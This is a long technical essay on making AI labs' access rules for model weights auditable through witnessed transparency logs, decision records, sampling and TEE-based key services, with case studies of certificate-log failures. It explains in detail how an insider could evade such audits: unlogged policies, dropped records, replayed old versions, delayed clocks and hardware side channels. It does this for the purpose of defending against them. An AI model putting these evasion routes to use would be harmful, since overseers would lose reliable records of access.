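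Since then the history appears to have stopped. In September 2026, SpaceXAI's GitHub page showed updates to other repositories that month, but the prompt repository had last been updated on November 18, 2025. The company had released two flagship models in the meantime. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) is dated August 12, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) says that the previous flagship came out a month earlier. The prompts may all have stayed the same for almost ten months, but it is much more likely that the repository no longer shows the prompts in use.

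The company did publish another set of prompts in July 2026, along with the source code of its programming tool, Grok Build. Users had just discovered that the tool could upload whole directories of their files to the company's cloud storage. Willison (2026) found in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that the code had arrived as a single commit. The commit showed what the tool did on the day of publication, but not when the uploading had begun or who had changed the code.

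To an outsider, an abandoned history looks the same as a history of rules that nobody has changed. Fresh cosignatures don't distinguish the two, since a witness will sign an unchanged checkpoint every day even if the lab is running rules it never logged. The lab could sign a daily statement that the latest logged version is the complete policy in force. A dishonest lab could still lie, but it could not later say that it had merely neglected the log, and a regulator would have a specific false statement to act on.

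### Parts of a prompt outside the published text

Anthropic has a much better publication record. It publishes current and past prompts for its Claude apps in an archive dating back to July 2024. In April 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its chat systems.

Even this history can mislead a careful reader. The published prompt for Claude Fable 5 included an instruction to warn an abusive user once before ending the conversation. The prompt for its successor, Fable 5.1, has no such instruction. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) had an OpenAI model summarise the differences, and it concluded that Anthropic had replaced the old procedure. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about ending conversations, it described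 a detailed procedure and attributed it to a separate block of instructions outside the published prompt. Models can be wrong about their own instructions, but this answer was specific enough to suggest that Anthropic had moved the rule somewhere unpublished instead of dropping it.

An access-policy log could mislead in the same way. If a lab moved its exceptions from the logged rule files to an unlogged database, the log would accurately show the exceptions being removed from the files, and a reader would conclude that the rules had become stricter.

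Millions of people could inspect the effects of Grok's prompts because the bot posts in public. An executive who uses an unreleased model leaves no public trace, so evidence about the rules in force has to come from inside the lab.

### Records that name the policy version

The usual source of such evidence is the decision record, a stored account of one granted or refused request that names the policy version applied. Suppose an engineer asks to copy a model's weights while version 6 is in force. The record might look like this:

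```
decision         48213
time             12 May 2026, 14:20 UTC
requester        employee 2207, group "weights-operations"
request          copy the weights of a model labelled "internal"
approver         employee 0931
policy version   6
policy digest    hash of the manifest for version 6
result           allow
```

An auditor can check this record against the policy log in three steps. First, the lab supplies an inclusion proof for the entry with that digest, under a checkpoint that a quorum of witnesses has cosigned. The auditor then checks that version 6 took effect before 14:20 on May 12 and that version 7 took effect after that time. Finally, the auditor obtains the text of version 6 and re-evaluates the request to see whether those rules allow it.

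If an administrator loaded an unlogged version and the recorder was honest, the record would contain a digest missing from the log, and the first step would fail. If the lab kept applying an old version after logging a stricter one, the second step would fail. The third step would reveal a fault in the enforcement software, or a record that lists a different version from the one the software applied.

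Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source program for evaluating access rules, already produces records of this kind. The example in its *Decision Logs* records a request to read `/salary/bob`, the result, the time, an identifier for the decision and the revision of the rules applied. The revision is a short encoded string that decodes to a name and the number 4071. A lab should add a hash of the whole policy version, because an administrator could give two different sets of rules the same number.

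### Keeping the records when systems fail

Records can also go missing by accident, for example when a database crashes a moment after the software grants a request. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a way to prevent this in Oathpost, a system that decides whether AI agents may take actions such as sending an email or querying a database. Oathpost writes each decision, with the policy version, to a hash chain in a database. It answers the agent only after the database confirms that the record is on disk. If it cannot write the record, it returns an error instead of a decision.

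Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, including killing the database, cutting the network and filling the disk. Shaw did five runs with each fault and five with none, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. A separate program kept its own list of every request and answer, and compared it with the chain after each run. Agents received 125,112 decisions, and none was missing from the chain or recorded twice.

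Shaw also ran a weakened version of the system, in which the database confirmed each record before it reached the disk, to check that the comparison could detect a loss. When Shaw killed the database, seven decisions that agents had already received disappeared, at least one in each of the five runs. Every chain still passed verification because the missing records were the newest, as in a truncation attack.

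The records list decisions but do not show whether the agent then acted on them. In 287 cases the chain contained a decision although the agent never received an answer, and in one case the agent had received a refusal. Another 4,548 answers arrived more than two seconds after the request, when Oathpost's standard client would already have stopped waiting. A recorded decision to let an engineer copy weights therefore shows that the engineer had permission, but an auditor would need the storage system's logs to learn whether the engineer copied anything.

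Software may also apply only part of a named policy version. When its cache failed, Oathpost decided some requests without the rules that depend on recent activity, such as limits on how often an agent may act. It marked those rules "not evaluated" in 2,118 records. Without that mark, an auditor would have assumed the software had applied the whole version. A lab's records should likewise include the result of each rule.

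Writing the record slows the system down, taking about 45% of the server's time per decision when the load was light. With one chain, Oathpost sustained a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99% of requests within half a second, although the figure ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 over five repetitions. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, so a lab's servers would give different results. A rate of 58.5 decisions a second is about five million a day, far more than the number of times staff would ask to copy weights. That might be too few to record every query to a popular model, but a lab could divide the records among several chains, and four chains handled about three times as many decisions as one.

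A lab would also have to decide what happens when no record can be written. By default, Oathpost lets the action run and notes that it ran without a decision, so Shaw's findings about blocked actions apply only to roles the customer has set to refuse. For access to weights, refusal is safer, with a separate emergency procedure for outages.

### How many records an auditor needs to check

Suppose that a hidden rule decided a fraction p of all recorded accesses, and that an auditor checks m records chosen at random. Each record has a probability of 1 − p of being unaffected. The probability that all m are unaffected is (1 − p)^m, so the probability of finding at least one affected record is

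```
P = 1 − (1 − p)^m
```

If the hidden rule decided 0.1% of accesses and the auditor checks 3,000 records, the probability that they include at least one of those accesses is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. If the rule decided a small fraction p of accesses, the auditor needs about 3/p records to reach 95%.

| Share of accesses decided by the hidden rule | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
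|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of records, provided that total is much larger than the sample. If the hidden rule decided the same share of accesses at two labs, a lab with 100 million records needs no larger a sample than one with a million.

A rule for one person may affect a very small share of a lab's access decisions. If a lab records ten million decisions a year and applies a hidden rule for an executive in 200 of them, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 6% chance of including one of the 200. The auditor would do better to sample separately from the most sensitive requests. If 20,000 of the records concern unreleased models, and all 200 of the executive's are among them, a random sample of 300 from that group has a 95% chance of including at least one.

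The auditor must choose the records, and the lab must be unable to change them after learning which ones the auditor wants. The lab can put the decision records in a separate Merkle log and have witnesses cosign its checkpoints. The auditor then picks entry numbers at random and requests those records with inclusion proofs. A program could compare the policy digest in every record with the policy log, so that step would not need sampling. Sampling is more useful for slower checks, such as whether the requester belonged to the group named in the record.

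Shaw notes that the same arithmetic is unreliable for 125,112 decisions without a loss. It would put the chance of losing any one decision at no more than about 0.0024%, with 95% confidence, but losses cluster in the few hundred milliseconds around a crash, and each kind of fault occurred only a few times. An auditor who draws records at random from the whole year avoids this problem, even if the executive's requests all fall in one week.

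### When the same person controls the rules and the recorder

The 95% figure assumes that the recorder accurately stored the accesses made under the hidden rule. In the running example, version 3 let the executive use the model without logging. The records would include none of the executive's requests, so p would be zero, and even an auditor who checked every record would find none of them.

Ordinary tools make this combination easy. Styra's *Decision Masking*, a manual for a product that manages Open Policy Agent, describes "drop rules" that keep chosen decisions out of the log. Companies have good reasons to use them, such as avoiding storing thousands of routine health checks. Styra also provides masking rules, which remove information from a record before the program stores it. Both kinds of rule belong to the `system.log` package, which is in the same bundle as the access rules. An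 administrator who can load an unlogged bundle can therefore use it to admit the executive and suppress the record.

An administrator might instead falsify the record by naming version 2 for a request that version 3 allowed. The auditor would notice when evaluating the request again, because version 2 would refuse it. To avoid detection, the administrator would have to falsify the request too, perhaps by attributing it to an engineer who did have permission. It may be simpler to bypass the enforcement point and read the weights directly from storage. Shaw assumes that the operator is honest and that every action passes through the system, so the experiment covers none of these cases. Shaw quotes a draft internet standard on the limits of audit records, according to which "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action produced a record.

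Comparing the history with records that somebody else keeps can help reveal omissions. Shaw's checker detected the seven lost decisions because it had the agents' own list of answers. The executive is a less useful source because they have good reason to keep quiet, but a cloud company that stores the weights might have an independent count of how often anyone read them. If it counted 41 reads in a month and the lab had decision records for only 40, an auditor would know that somebody had gained access without leaving a record. This works best for rare events such as copying weights. A few hundred extra queries to a model that thousands of employees use would be hard to notice in a total. A lab that owns its data centres may also have no outside company to ask.

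The lab can also have a separate team control the recorder and the list of decisions it drops, with no power over either for people who edit the access rules. An administrator would then need an accomplice to hide a version, but a chief executive with authority over both teams could still order them to cooperate. The lab can rule out a hidden version 3 without relying on either team's honesty only if the enforcement point refuses any policy missing from the witnessed log.

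## How to make an unlogged policy unusable

If the enforcement point requires proof that a policy is in the log, an administrator who wants to apply version 3 must log it first, so the witnesses have evidence of it before the executive sends a prompt. Outsiders no longer have to search for hidden rules, but they have to make sure that nobody can replace or bypass the software that checks the proof.

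### Checking the proof before loading a policy

The lab builds the public keys of the log and the witnesses into the enforcement software. When somebody supplies a policy version, the software takes these steps:

Before using a policy, the system that enforces it recomputes the commitment from the policy and its salt, and compares it with the one in the log entry. It then computes a root hash from the entry and the inclusion proof, and compares it with the root in the checkpoint. Next, it checks the lab's signature on the checkpoint and the cosignatures of at least k of the n witnesses, and confirms that those cosignatures are recent, for example less than an hour old. Finally, it checks that no later version has replaced this one.

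If any check fails, refuse every request that depends on the policy.
```

The software must repeat steps 3 to 5 at regular intervals, or a policy it loaded in March could still be in force in December. The witnesses' keys and the quorum size must be built into the software. If they were in a settings file, an administrator could substitute friendly witnesses.

The first four steps need little code. Valsorda added a log, witnesses and proof checking to a keyserver in fewer than 500 lines. The lookup program accepts a key only with a valid proof and cosignatures from two of three witnesses. Valsorda calls such a proof a "spicy signature" because a program can check it offline against keys it already has, like an ordinary signature.

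The Go checksum database is a simple precedent. When a project uses a public package for the first time, the Go tools request the package's hash from the database. According to Go's design document, the reply contains the record, its number in the log and a signed root, and programs should never use the data before authenticating it. The Go Blog explains that the tools check an inclusion proof and a consistency proof before adding the hash to the project's list of approved packages.

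A programmer who switches this check off mainly endangers their own project. A lab administrator could have a motive to switch it off, so the lab needs a way to stop its own staff from doing so.

### Google's access-policy log

Google has a system that withholds data unless the access policy is in a public log. A limited search in late 2026 found no closer deployed precedent. Google first used the system in Gboard, its Android keyboard app, to learn new words without seeing what any one person types. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) report in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* that the system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

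The system depends on trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected areas of a computer that encrypt their memory and prevent even the machine's administrators from accessing it. When a TEE starts, the processor hashes the first software to load, which hashes the next layer, and so on up to the application. The processor then signs the result, producing an attestation. A remote phone can use the attestation to check which software the machine is running. The attestation can also show that this software created a particular public key.

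Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, describe how the phone uses this:

1. A program called the ledger, running in a TEE, creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
2. The phone receives the ledger's public key, its attestation and an access policy that lists the programs allowed to process the data. It checks all three.
3. The phone encrypts its data so that only the ledger can unlock it, and binds the policy to the encrypted key. If Google later substitutes a looser policy, decryption fails.
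4. A processing program in another TEE sends the ledger its own attestation. The ledger releases the key only if the policy allows that program, with those settings, and the program has not already used the data as often as the policy permits.

In one example, the policy lets one program select some of the data and a second program add it up with random noise that hides each person's contribution. Each program may read the data only once, because otherwise Google could run the second program many times and average out the noise.

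In the original design, phones accepted any ledger software and policy on a list that Google supplied, and kept a record of what they had accepted. A researcher could inspect one phone's record, but could not learn what Google had sent to the others. In March 2025, Eichner and colleagues added a public log. Google signs each version of the ledger software and each access policy, and publishes the signatures in Rekor, a log run by the Sigstore project. Gboard now requires inclusion proofs for both before it uploads anything. Anyone who watches Rekor for signatures made with Google's key can find every policy that any phone could accept. Google can still write a policy and keep it out of Rekor, but it will receive no data under that policy.

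Two parts of the design are weaker than a lab would want. Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs are reliable only if the log's operator handles its signing key properly. Rekor's operator is independent of Google, so Google could not forge a proof alone, but anyone with the operator's key could show phones a log that the public never sees. Phones could require a second signature on each policy, for example from an independent auditor, but the production system did not use this option. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes an extension of the system to Google's Recorder app in October 2025, with no second signer and no witnesses.

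Rekor has made some progress towards witnessing. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, from the same month, introduced a new version of the log and promised that witnessing would follow soon. Sigstore's release notes for November 10, 2025 list "Enable log witnessing". But Sigstore later decided to keep version 1 as the default for its public service "for the foreseeable future". The same late-2026 search found no evidence that the public log carries witnesses' cosignatures, or that Google's phones require them.

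### Why a lab's weights are harder to protect

Google's system protects users' data from Google. Millions of phones that Google does not own encrypt the data before Google receives it, and they accept or reject a policy. An AI lab, by contrast, creates its model's weights, so it has them in readable form before any protection begins. It also owns the machines that would check the proofs.

The lab could still adopt much of the design. It could encrypt the weights and give the key to a program that, like Google's ledger, runs in a TEE. This key service would release the key only to model-serving software whose attestation shows that it performs the five checks. If an administrator removed the checks, the software's hash would change, and the key service would not give the altered copy the key.

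Google's phones bind each upload to one fixed policy. A lab can't permanently bind its weights to version 2, because it will need to change the rules while the weights stay the same. The key service must instead accept the newest version in the witnessed log, which makes step 5 essential.

Google publishes its policies and the code they refer to, whereas a lab would keep its rules secret. Eichner and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem, because some companies want to run confidential code on users' data. They let the confidential code handle one person's data at a time and have public code add noise afterwards. A lab could similarly publish the code that checks proofs and keep the rules confidential.

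### Logs of software images at Apple and Google

Apple and Google both log the software of cloud services that answer users' AI requests. For Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, Apple publishes the hash of every production software image in an append-only log, and a user's device sends its request only to servers that attest to running a logged image.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for its Gemini models. Google publishes the hashes of the server programs before the programs handle any traffic. An internal Google service compares each server's attestation with Google's own internal values and gives a secret key to the servers that pass. Users' devices communicate only with servers that have such a key. As of November 2025, outside experts could not yet inspect the attestations, though Google planned to allow this in later releases. Outsiders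 could therefore see the published hashes, but had to rely on Google and its auditors to confirm that the servers ran only the matching programs.

A log of software images covers a lab's access rules only if the rules are part of the image. Some rules could be built in this way. For example, a program with no command for exporting weights can't export them, whatever the policy file permits, and adding the command would require a new image with a new hash. But group memberships and exceptions change too often to build into the software, so the lab would have to log both the software and the policy it reads.

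### Old policies with valid proofs

Suppose version 6 of the policy lets a group of engineers copy the weights, and version 7 ends that permission. Version 6 remains in the log, so it has a valid inclusion proof under every later checkpoint. An administrator could use this morning's checkpoint, with fresh cosignatures, to load version 6 again, and the first four checks would succeed. Valsorda notes the same limitation in the keyserver, whose proofs show that a key is in the log but not that it is a person's latest key.

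If the log contains only complete policy versions, the newest version is the last entry. The enforcement point can then check whether a version is the newest by comparing its position in the log with the number of entries in the checkpoint. Version 6 is the sixth of seven entries, so it fails. A real log would probably also contain emergency approvals and batches of membership changes, so the last entry might not be a policy version.

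The enforcement point can solve this by reading the whole log. It downloads every entry added since its last check, confirms that the entries produce the root in the new checkpoint, and works out which rules are current. Even if a lab logged 500 changes a day as separate 500-byte entries, the log would grow by only about 90 MB a year.

Reading every entry is much harder when the log is shared with strangers. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes an attempt to search the first version of Rekor for entries made in the name of one of the company's tools. The scan ran about 50 times more slowly than the log was growing. The second version provides entries in bundles of 256, which made the scan roughly a hundred times faster, so one process could keep up.

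Messaging companies use a different solution, key transparency, because a phone can't download every user's records. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026) describes a log that works like a searchable map. Each user has a label, and each new encryption key for that user gets the next version number. One tree gives every label and version a fixed place, and a second tree records each new state of the first. To prove that version 7 is the newest, the operator shows that version 7 is in its place and that the place for version 8 is empty.

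The map makes lookups efficient but needs additional checking. An ordinary witness would confirm that the operator had only added to the second tree, but not that the operator had kept every label in the first tree. Either the owner of each label must regularly look it up, or an outside auditor must process every change. The auditor sees the number and timing of changes, but not whose keys they concern. The auditor's signature may lag behind the log, so the users' software must limit how old an answer can be.

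If a log holds only a few thousand policy versions, reading all of it is simpler than using a map and requires no map auditor. A map would be more useful to a lab with separate rules for thousands of models and groups, and many enforcement points that each needed only a few of those rules. Valsorda and others are designing an index that adds map-style search to an ordinary log, and expected it to be ready for production before the end of 2026.

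### Keeping the checks up to date

An administrator could also cut the enforcement point off from new checkpoints. If the enforcement point accepts cosignatures up to 24 hours old, version 6 can stay in force for up to 24 hours after version 7 enters the log. The Update Framework, a system for distributing software safely, handles the same attack with a small timestamp file. The publisher renews this file more often than the others so that nobody can pass off an outdated collection of files as current (Petrov, 2026). Google similarly limits how long its signed statements about software are valid, according to Transparency.dev.

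These time limits need a reliable clock, which a TEE does not have. The machine's operator can report a false time or delay a reply from an honest time server. Google's ledger uses a clock that may be wrong but never runs backwards, and phones refuse to upload if the ledger's clock differs too much from their own. Eichner and colleagues concede that Google could still slow the clock after an upload and so keep the data readable for longer than it promised.

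They were considering Roughtime, a protocol in which the client sends a random number and the server signs it together with the time, so the signed reply cannot have existed before the client asked. There were few Roughtime servers when they wrote, but a lab's witnesses could do something similar by signing the enforcement point's random number along with the latest checkpoint they have accepted. An administrator could block the replies, but the enforcement point would then refuse access.

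The enforcement point could also store the highest version number it has received and reject any lower version. This fails if somebody restores the machine from a backup made before version 7. Google's original ledger kept its record of past uses in the same memory as its decryption keys, so restarting it to erase the record would also have destroyed the keys.

### Who could still get around the check

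The key service decides which software may have the weights, so its list of approved programs is a second access policy. An administrator who can edit that list could approve a program that skips the five checks. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Verifier Governance* (2025) requires services that check attestations to apply the current policy and to keep tamper-evident histories of their policies, keys and decisions, including who approved each change.

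This second policy can easily become the weak point in existing cloud services. Google Cloud's Confidential Space runs a program in a TEE and attests to its hash. Transparency.dev describes a witness whose signing key is available only to a program with a particular hash, and Sachde proposes the same protection for a certificate log. In both cases the restriction is a few lines in a cloud access rule. Sachde points out that Google records any change to such a rule in an audit log, but an administrator with the right permissions can still change the rule. The security company NCC Group (2025) warned that customers might also leave out, by mistake, the line that gives access only to production images. A debug image, which is meant for testing, could then gain access to their data.

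A lab could log its list of approved software the same way as its main policy, and require the key service to check proof that the list was logged. Somebody must still control the key service's own software. The lab could build in rules that no administrator can change, or split the key among five outside organisations and require three of them to verify an attestation before the weights can be decrypted. These organisations would need to act only when a server started, not for each request.

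An attestation doesn't show that the software is trustworthy, because a lab could write a program with a hidden way around the checks and attest to it truthfully. Outsiders would need to read the source code, build the program themselves and confirm that its hash matches the attested one. Google publishes the source code and build instructions for its ledger software, and keeps the first layer of firmware small enough for one expert to review in full. A lab that didn't want to publish its model-serving code could move the proof checks into a small separate program and publish only that.

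The processor's manufacturer also has to be trustworthy, because it vouches for the keys that sign attestations. Eichner and colleagues argue that users' privacy is safe as long as either the hardware works as promised or nobody has compromised the rest of the system. But an outsider who suspects a lab's leadership assumes the rest of the system may be compromised, so they depend entirely on the hardware. If the lab also designs the chips, as Google does for the processors that run Gemini, it controls the hardware design as well as the rest of the system.

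Even a perfect key service cannot control copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Training produces many intermediate copies, and engineers may make others for testing or backup. An executive with one readable copy and enough computers could run the model with no policy at all. To rule this out, the lab would have to train the model inside protected hardware and encrypt the weights before they left it. Google's system can train models in TEEs on users' data, but Eichner and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that few of the specialised chips used for machine learning supported this kind of protection. Google has since described a hardened platform for running Gemini on such chips, but training a frontier model on them is harder. A lab that encrypts the weights only after training can show that its official servers obey the logged policy, but it cannot show that the model exists nowhere else.

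### Weaknesses of the hardware

Eichner and colleagues exclude flaws in the processor or the protected software, physical tampering, and side channels from their guarantees. A side channel is any behaviour of a program, such as how long it takes to run, that reveals information about the data it handles. On the AMD processors that Google used, a machine's operator can see which areas of memory a protected program is using. The processor also encrypts the same data at the same memory location in the same way every time, so the operator can tell whether a value has changed. This information can sometimes reveal a secret key.

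Eichner and colleagues knew of no way to prevent physical tampering, such as cutting the power at a chosen moment or recording the signals between chips. This is a serious gap for an AI lab that owns its data centres, because its staff can spend months with the machines without outsiders knowing. An attacker who extracted one processor's signing key could forge that processor's attestations and use them to obtain the weights.

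The lab could put the key service in buildings run by another organization and spread it across processors from different manufacturers, so that an attacker would have to break more than one design. Eichner and colleagues hope to combine TEEs with cryptographic methods that divide a secret calculation among several parties. This combination could protect the small calculations of a key service but would probably be too slow to run a large model. With present hardware, the five checks are a strong barrier to an administrator working alone at a keyboard, but a much weaker one to a chief executive who can order hardware engineers to help.

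### Outages and emergencies

If too many witnesses go offline, the enforcement point will eventually refuse to grant access. The limit on the age of cosignatures determines how long it can keep granting access. With a one-hour limit, an outdated policy can be used for only an hour, but a longer outage stops the lab's work. A 24-hour limit allows more time for repairs, but it also gives a dishonest administrator that much longer to use an outdated policy. A lab could use a short limit for copying weights, which is rarely urgent, and a longer one for ordinary queries.

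The key service is another single point of failure. The Confidential Computing Consortium warns that an outage of the service that checks attestations can be "catastrophic" for everything that depends on it, and recommends running several copies in different regions. Google runs its key service on several machines that keep their shared state in agreement. The service stores keys only in memory, so Google Parfait's code repository, *Confidential Federated Compute*, warns that restarting it makes the uploaded data permanently unreadable. Google can replace that data by collecting more words from Gboard users, but a lab that lost the key to its best model would have to train the model again. The lab would want a spare key, perhaps divided among outside organisations, but anyone who assembled it could decrypt the weights without a policy check.

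Programs that are supposed to refuse access sometimes fall back on a weaker method. The NVIDIA tool normally records its signatures in the second version of Rekor and stops with an error if certain settings are missing. But if its saved list of logs is out of date, it can switch to the first version with only a warning in its own records. An enforcement point needs testing for such fallbacks, because an administrator could trigger one deliberately.

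Google allows no emergency access to users' data in Private AI Compute. A lab could likewise allow no emergency copying of weights, but engineers might need other powers during an attack when the witnesses are unreachable. The lab could log an emergency version of the policy in advance, collect cosignatures for it, and let the enforcement point accept it without a recent timestamp. But an administrator could then activate that version at any time by disconnecting the network. The emergency version should therefore never permit unlogged use, and should permit only actions that would do little harm if misused, such as shutting down a model or suspending an account.

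## What happens when a log breaks by accident

When witnesses go offline, the lab can wait for them to return, but some faults damage a log permanently. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Andrew Ayer, who runs the certificate-monitoring service Cert Spotter, counted 23 failures of Certificate Transparency logs between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal. Most came from the design of the logging software, from databases or from careless administration. Two came from cosmic rays and one from an intruder. The list includes no operator that falsified its own log, although four of the causes are unknown. An AI lab whose log failed a proof could therefore plausibly argue that honestly run logs fail too.

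### A flipped bit, an exposed key and overloaded databases

At 01:02 UTC on June 30, 2021, Cert Spotter raised an alarm about Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate company DigiCert. As Ayer recounts in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), Cert Spotter had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and computed a root that did not match the one DigiCert had signed. DigiCert reported that one entry had "shifted one bit" before it signed the root. Ayer tested this explanation by flipping each bit of the entry's correct hash in turn, and found that one of the altered hashes was in the tree.

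DigiCert could not repair the log. Correcting the hash would have changed a root it had already signed, and nobody can find a certificate that matches the wrong hash. DigiCert made the log read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it. In the incident thread, Andrew Ayer contrasted this with an earlier fault in the Nimbus 2018 log, whose operator could still serve entries that matched the signed root.

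Witnesses would not have caught the Yeti fault, because the tree containing the wrong hash was still append-only. Someone outside DigiCert had to download every entry and rebuild the tree to find the error.

The intruder on Ayer's list reached DigiCert's CT2 log on May 2, 2020, through a flaw in Salt, a program for administering many servers at once. The next day, Rowley (2020) announced in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* that the intruder had gained access to the log's signing key, apparently without realising it, and had used the servers for something else. DigiCert began making the log read-only and called any receipt issued after 7 p.m. on May 2 suspect. A day later, DigiCert (2020) moved the cutoff to 5 p.m. Its other logs ran on separate systems and were unaffected. Google's browser team retired CT2 from Chrome because "Chrome cannot distinguish accidental misbehavior from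 intentional misbehavior", according to O'Brien (2020) in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*.

In March 2025, three more DigiCert logs failed because their databases had too little capacity. *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) gives the company's account. Google told DigiCert on March 17 that the logs had missed deadlines for adding certificates. DigiCert's engineers looked into it the next day and reported no major problem. The database for one log, Nessie 2025, was limited to 10,000 disk operations a second but needed at least 20,000. Some of that log's entries were still missing from the tree days later. Automatic alerts had been arriving since March 20, but nobody acted on them until March 31. DigiCert blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership.

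Chrome retired the other two logs from April 14 because it kept finding certificates that the logs' operator had promised to add but hadn't, as DeBlasio (2025) explains in *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome*.

Nessie had about 880 million entries when it failed, so a policy log with a few thousand would be unlikely to fail in this way. Other faults can affect a log of any size. In 2017, a log run by the company Venafi accidentally created a split view by signing conflicting roots after an outage at its storage provider, according to the thread *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (2017). Gable (2022) reports in *Oak 2022* that a database migration left a few entries in a Let's Encrypt log with timestamps days or weeks too late. If the same thing happened to version 4 of the lab's policy, it would look like an attempt to falsify the date.

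### Telling a fault from tampering

A failed consistency proof shows that the history changed, but not why. *SoK*, a survey of transparency logs (Hicks, 2023), cites a proof that nobody can fabricate evidence of misconduct against a Certificate Transparency log that follows the protocol. But after a botched recovery, an honest operator's log may no longer follow it. The evidence of misconduct is then genuine, and identical to the evidence that deliberate tampering would leave.

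Outsiders can test some explanations. If the hash of version 3 differs from the logged hash by one bit, they can be confident that they have the true text. Only 257 hashes are within one bit of the logged hash, so an insider would need about 2^248 attempts to find a false text that produced one of them. If the damage is in the text instead, an investigator can flip each bit in turn and check whether the hash then matches. A 10,000-byte policy has 80,000 bits, which a laptop can test in seconds.

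An insider would do better to claim that a disk failure destroyed version 3, because there would be nothing left to test. Evidence for or against the claim would be in the lab's own maintenance records. Hicks warns that operators with privileged access to error records can manipulate what they disclose, citing Horizon, an accounting system linked to one of Britain's biggest miscarriages of justice.

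According to the Chrome team's guide to log states, Chrome treats serious non-compliance as having the highest severity, whatever the cause, and retires the log. It can do this because browsers require each certificate to have receipts from several logs. When Yeti 2022 failed, existing certificates continued to work, and issuers could send new ones to other logs.

A lab's policy log has no such substitute. If a regulator retired it after a fault, the only witnessed history of the lab's rules would end, which an insider might want. But if the regulator accepted the lab's explanation and let it start the log again, the insider would have an easy way to get rid of version 3. The lab can avoid both problems only by making accidental damage rare and repairable.

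### What file-based logs prevent

Newer certificate logs store their entries in plain files instead of a database. Each file, called a tile, contains 256 entries or hashes and never changes once it is full. Let's Encrypt moved to this design because its old logs cost almost a million dollars a year to run and one test log failed when its database reached a size limit (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). Any web server can deliver tiles, and outsiders can copy them without overloading the log.

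The new logs also issue a receipt only after the certificate is in the tree. The older ones issued the receipt first, so they could accept certificates faster than they could add them, or lose some. Ayer estimates that storing tiles, waiting for a signed root and protecting against configuration mistakes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

File-based logs can still fail. On July 30, 2025, two brief storage errors left Cloudflare's Raio2025h2a log missing tiles that Cloudflare could not recover. *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (Valenta, 2025) reports that the company's monitor detected the gap within an hour but did not raise an alarm, and that Cloudflare learned of it from outsiders the next day. Browsers had not yet accepted the log, so Cloudflare replaced it.

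Cloudflare later repaired the same family of logs in a way that would be more worrying in a policy log. It had stored incomplete supporting data with some certificates. The tree's hashes did not cover that data, so Cloudflare could rewrite it without breaking any proof. Cloudflare announced the repair, and Chrome's team welcomed a result "indistinguishable from a log that never had an issue". If a policy log's hashes left out the approver's name or the stated reason, a lab could change those in the same way, so the hash must cover every field of an entry.

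Before a lab signs each checkpoint, two separate computers could also rebuild the whole tree from the stored entries and compare roots. This would take a lot of computation for a log with a billion entries, but a lab's log would be much smaller. The check would have caught the flipped bit in Yeti 2022.

### Restarting after version 6

Suppose witnesses have cosigned the lab's log through version 6 when a storage fault destroys the signing key, the text of version 3 and all the stored hashes. The lab still has the texts of the other five versions. Without the key it cannot sign another checkpoint for the old log, so it has to start a new log for versions 7 and 8.

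An outsider who has only the checkpoint for size 6 can prove that the log had six entries and roughly when the witnesses last signed it. If the lab produced six texts, the outsider could recompute R6 and check whether any was false. But the lab has only five, and nobody can connect any of them to R6 without the missing hash, h3.

Older checkpoints help. If outsiders also kept those for sizes 2 and 4, they can use these equations:

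```
R2 = SHA-256( 0x01 || h1 || h2 )
R4 = SHA-256( 0x01 || R2 || SHA-256( 0x01 || h3 || h4 ) )
R6 = SHA-256( 0x01 || R4 || SHA-256( 0x01 || h5 || h6 ) )
```

The first checkpoint verifies versions 1 and 2, and the third verifies versions 5 and 6. The second still needs h3, so losing version 3 also leaves version 4 unproven. Version 4 ended the executive's unlogged access, but the lab could show a false copy of it, and the checkpoints could not be used to disprove it.

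| What outsiders kept | Surviving versions they can verify | What they can establish about version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint for size 6 | None | It existed |
| Checkpoints for sizes 2, 4 and 6 | 1, 2, 5 and 6 | It existed |
| Checkpoint for size 6 and all six leaf hashes | 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 | Whether a text offered as version 3 is genuine |
| Checkpoint for size 6 and a full copy with the texts | 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 | The original text |

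The six leaf hashes total only 192 bytes, so there is little reason not to keep them. Witnesses need to store only the latest checkpoint, as Valsorda points out, so someone else has to keep the older checkpoints and the leaf hashes.

The new log should begin with an entry containing the old log's final checkpoint and its cosignatures. Versions 7 and 8 are then the second and third entries. If c is the leaf hash of the first entry, the new root is

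```
N3 = SHA-256( 0x01 || SHA-256( 0x01 || c || h7 ) || h8 )
```

Anyone who holds N3 therefore has a commitment to R6, and through it to the first six versions. This prevents the lab from quietly replacing the old log with a different history, though it does not recover version 3.

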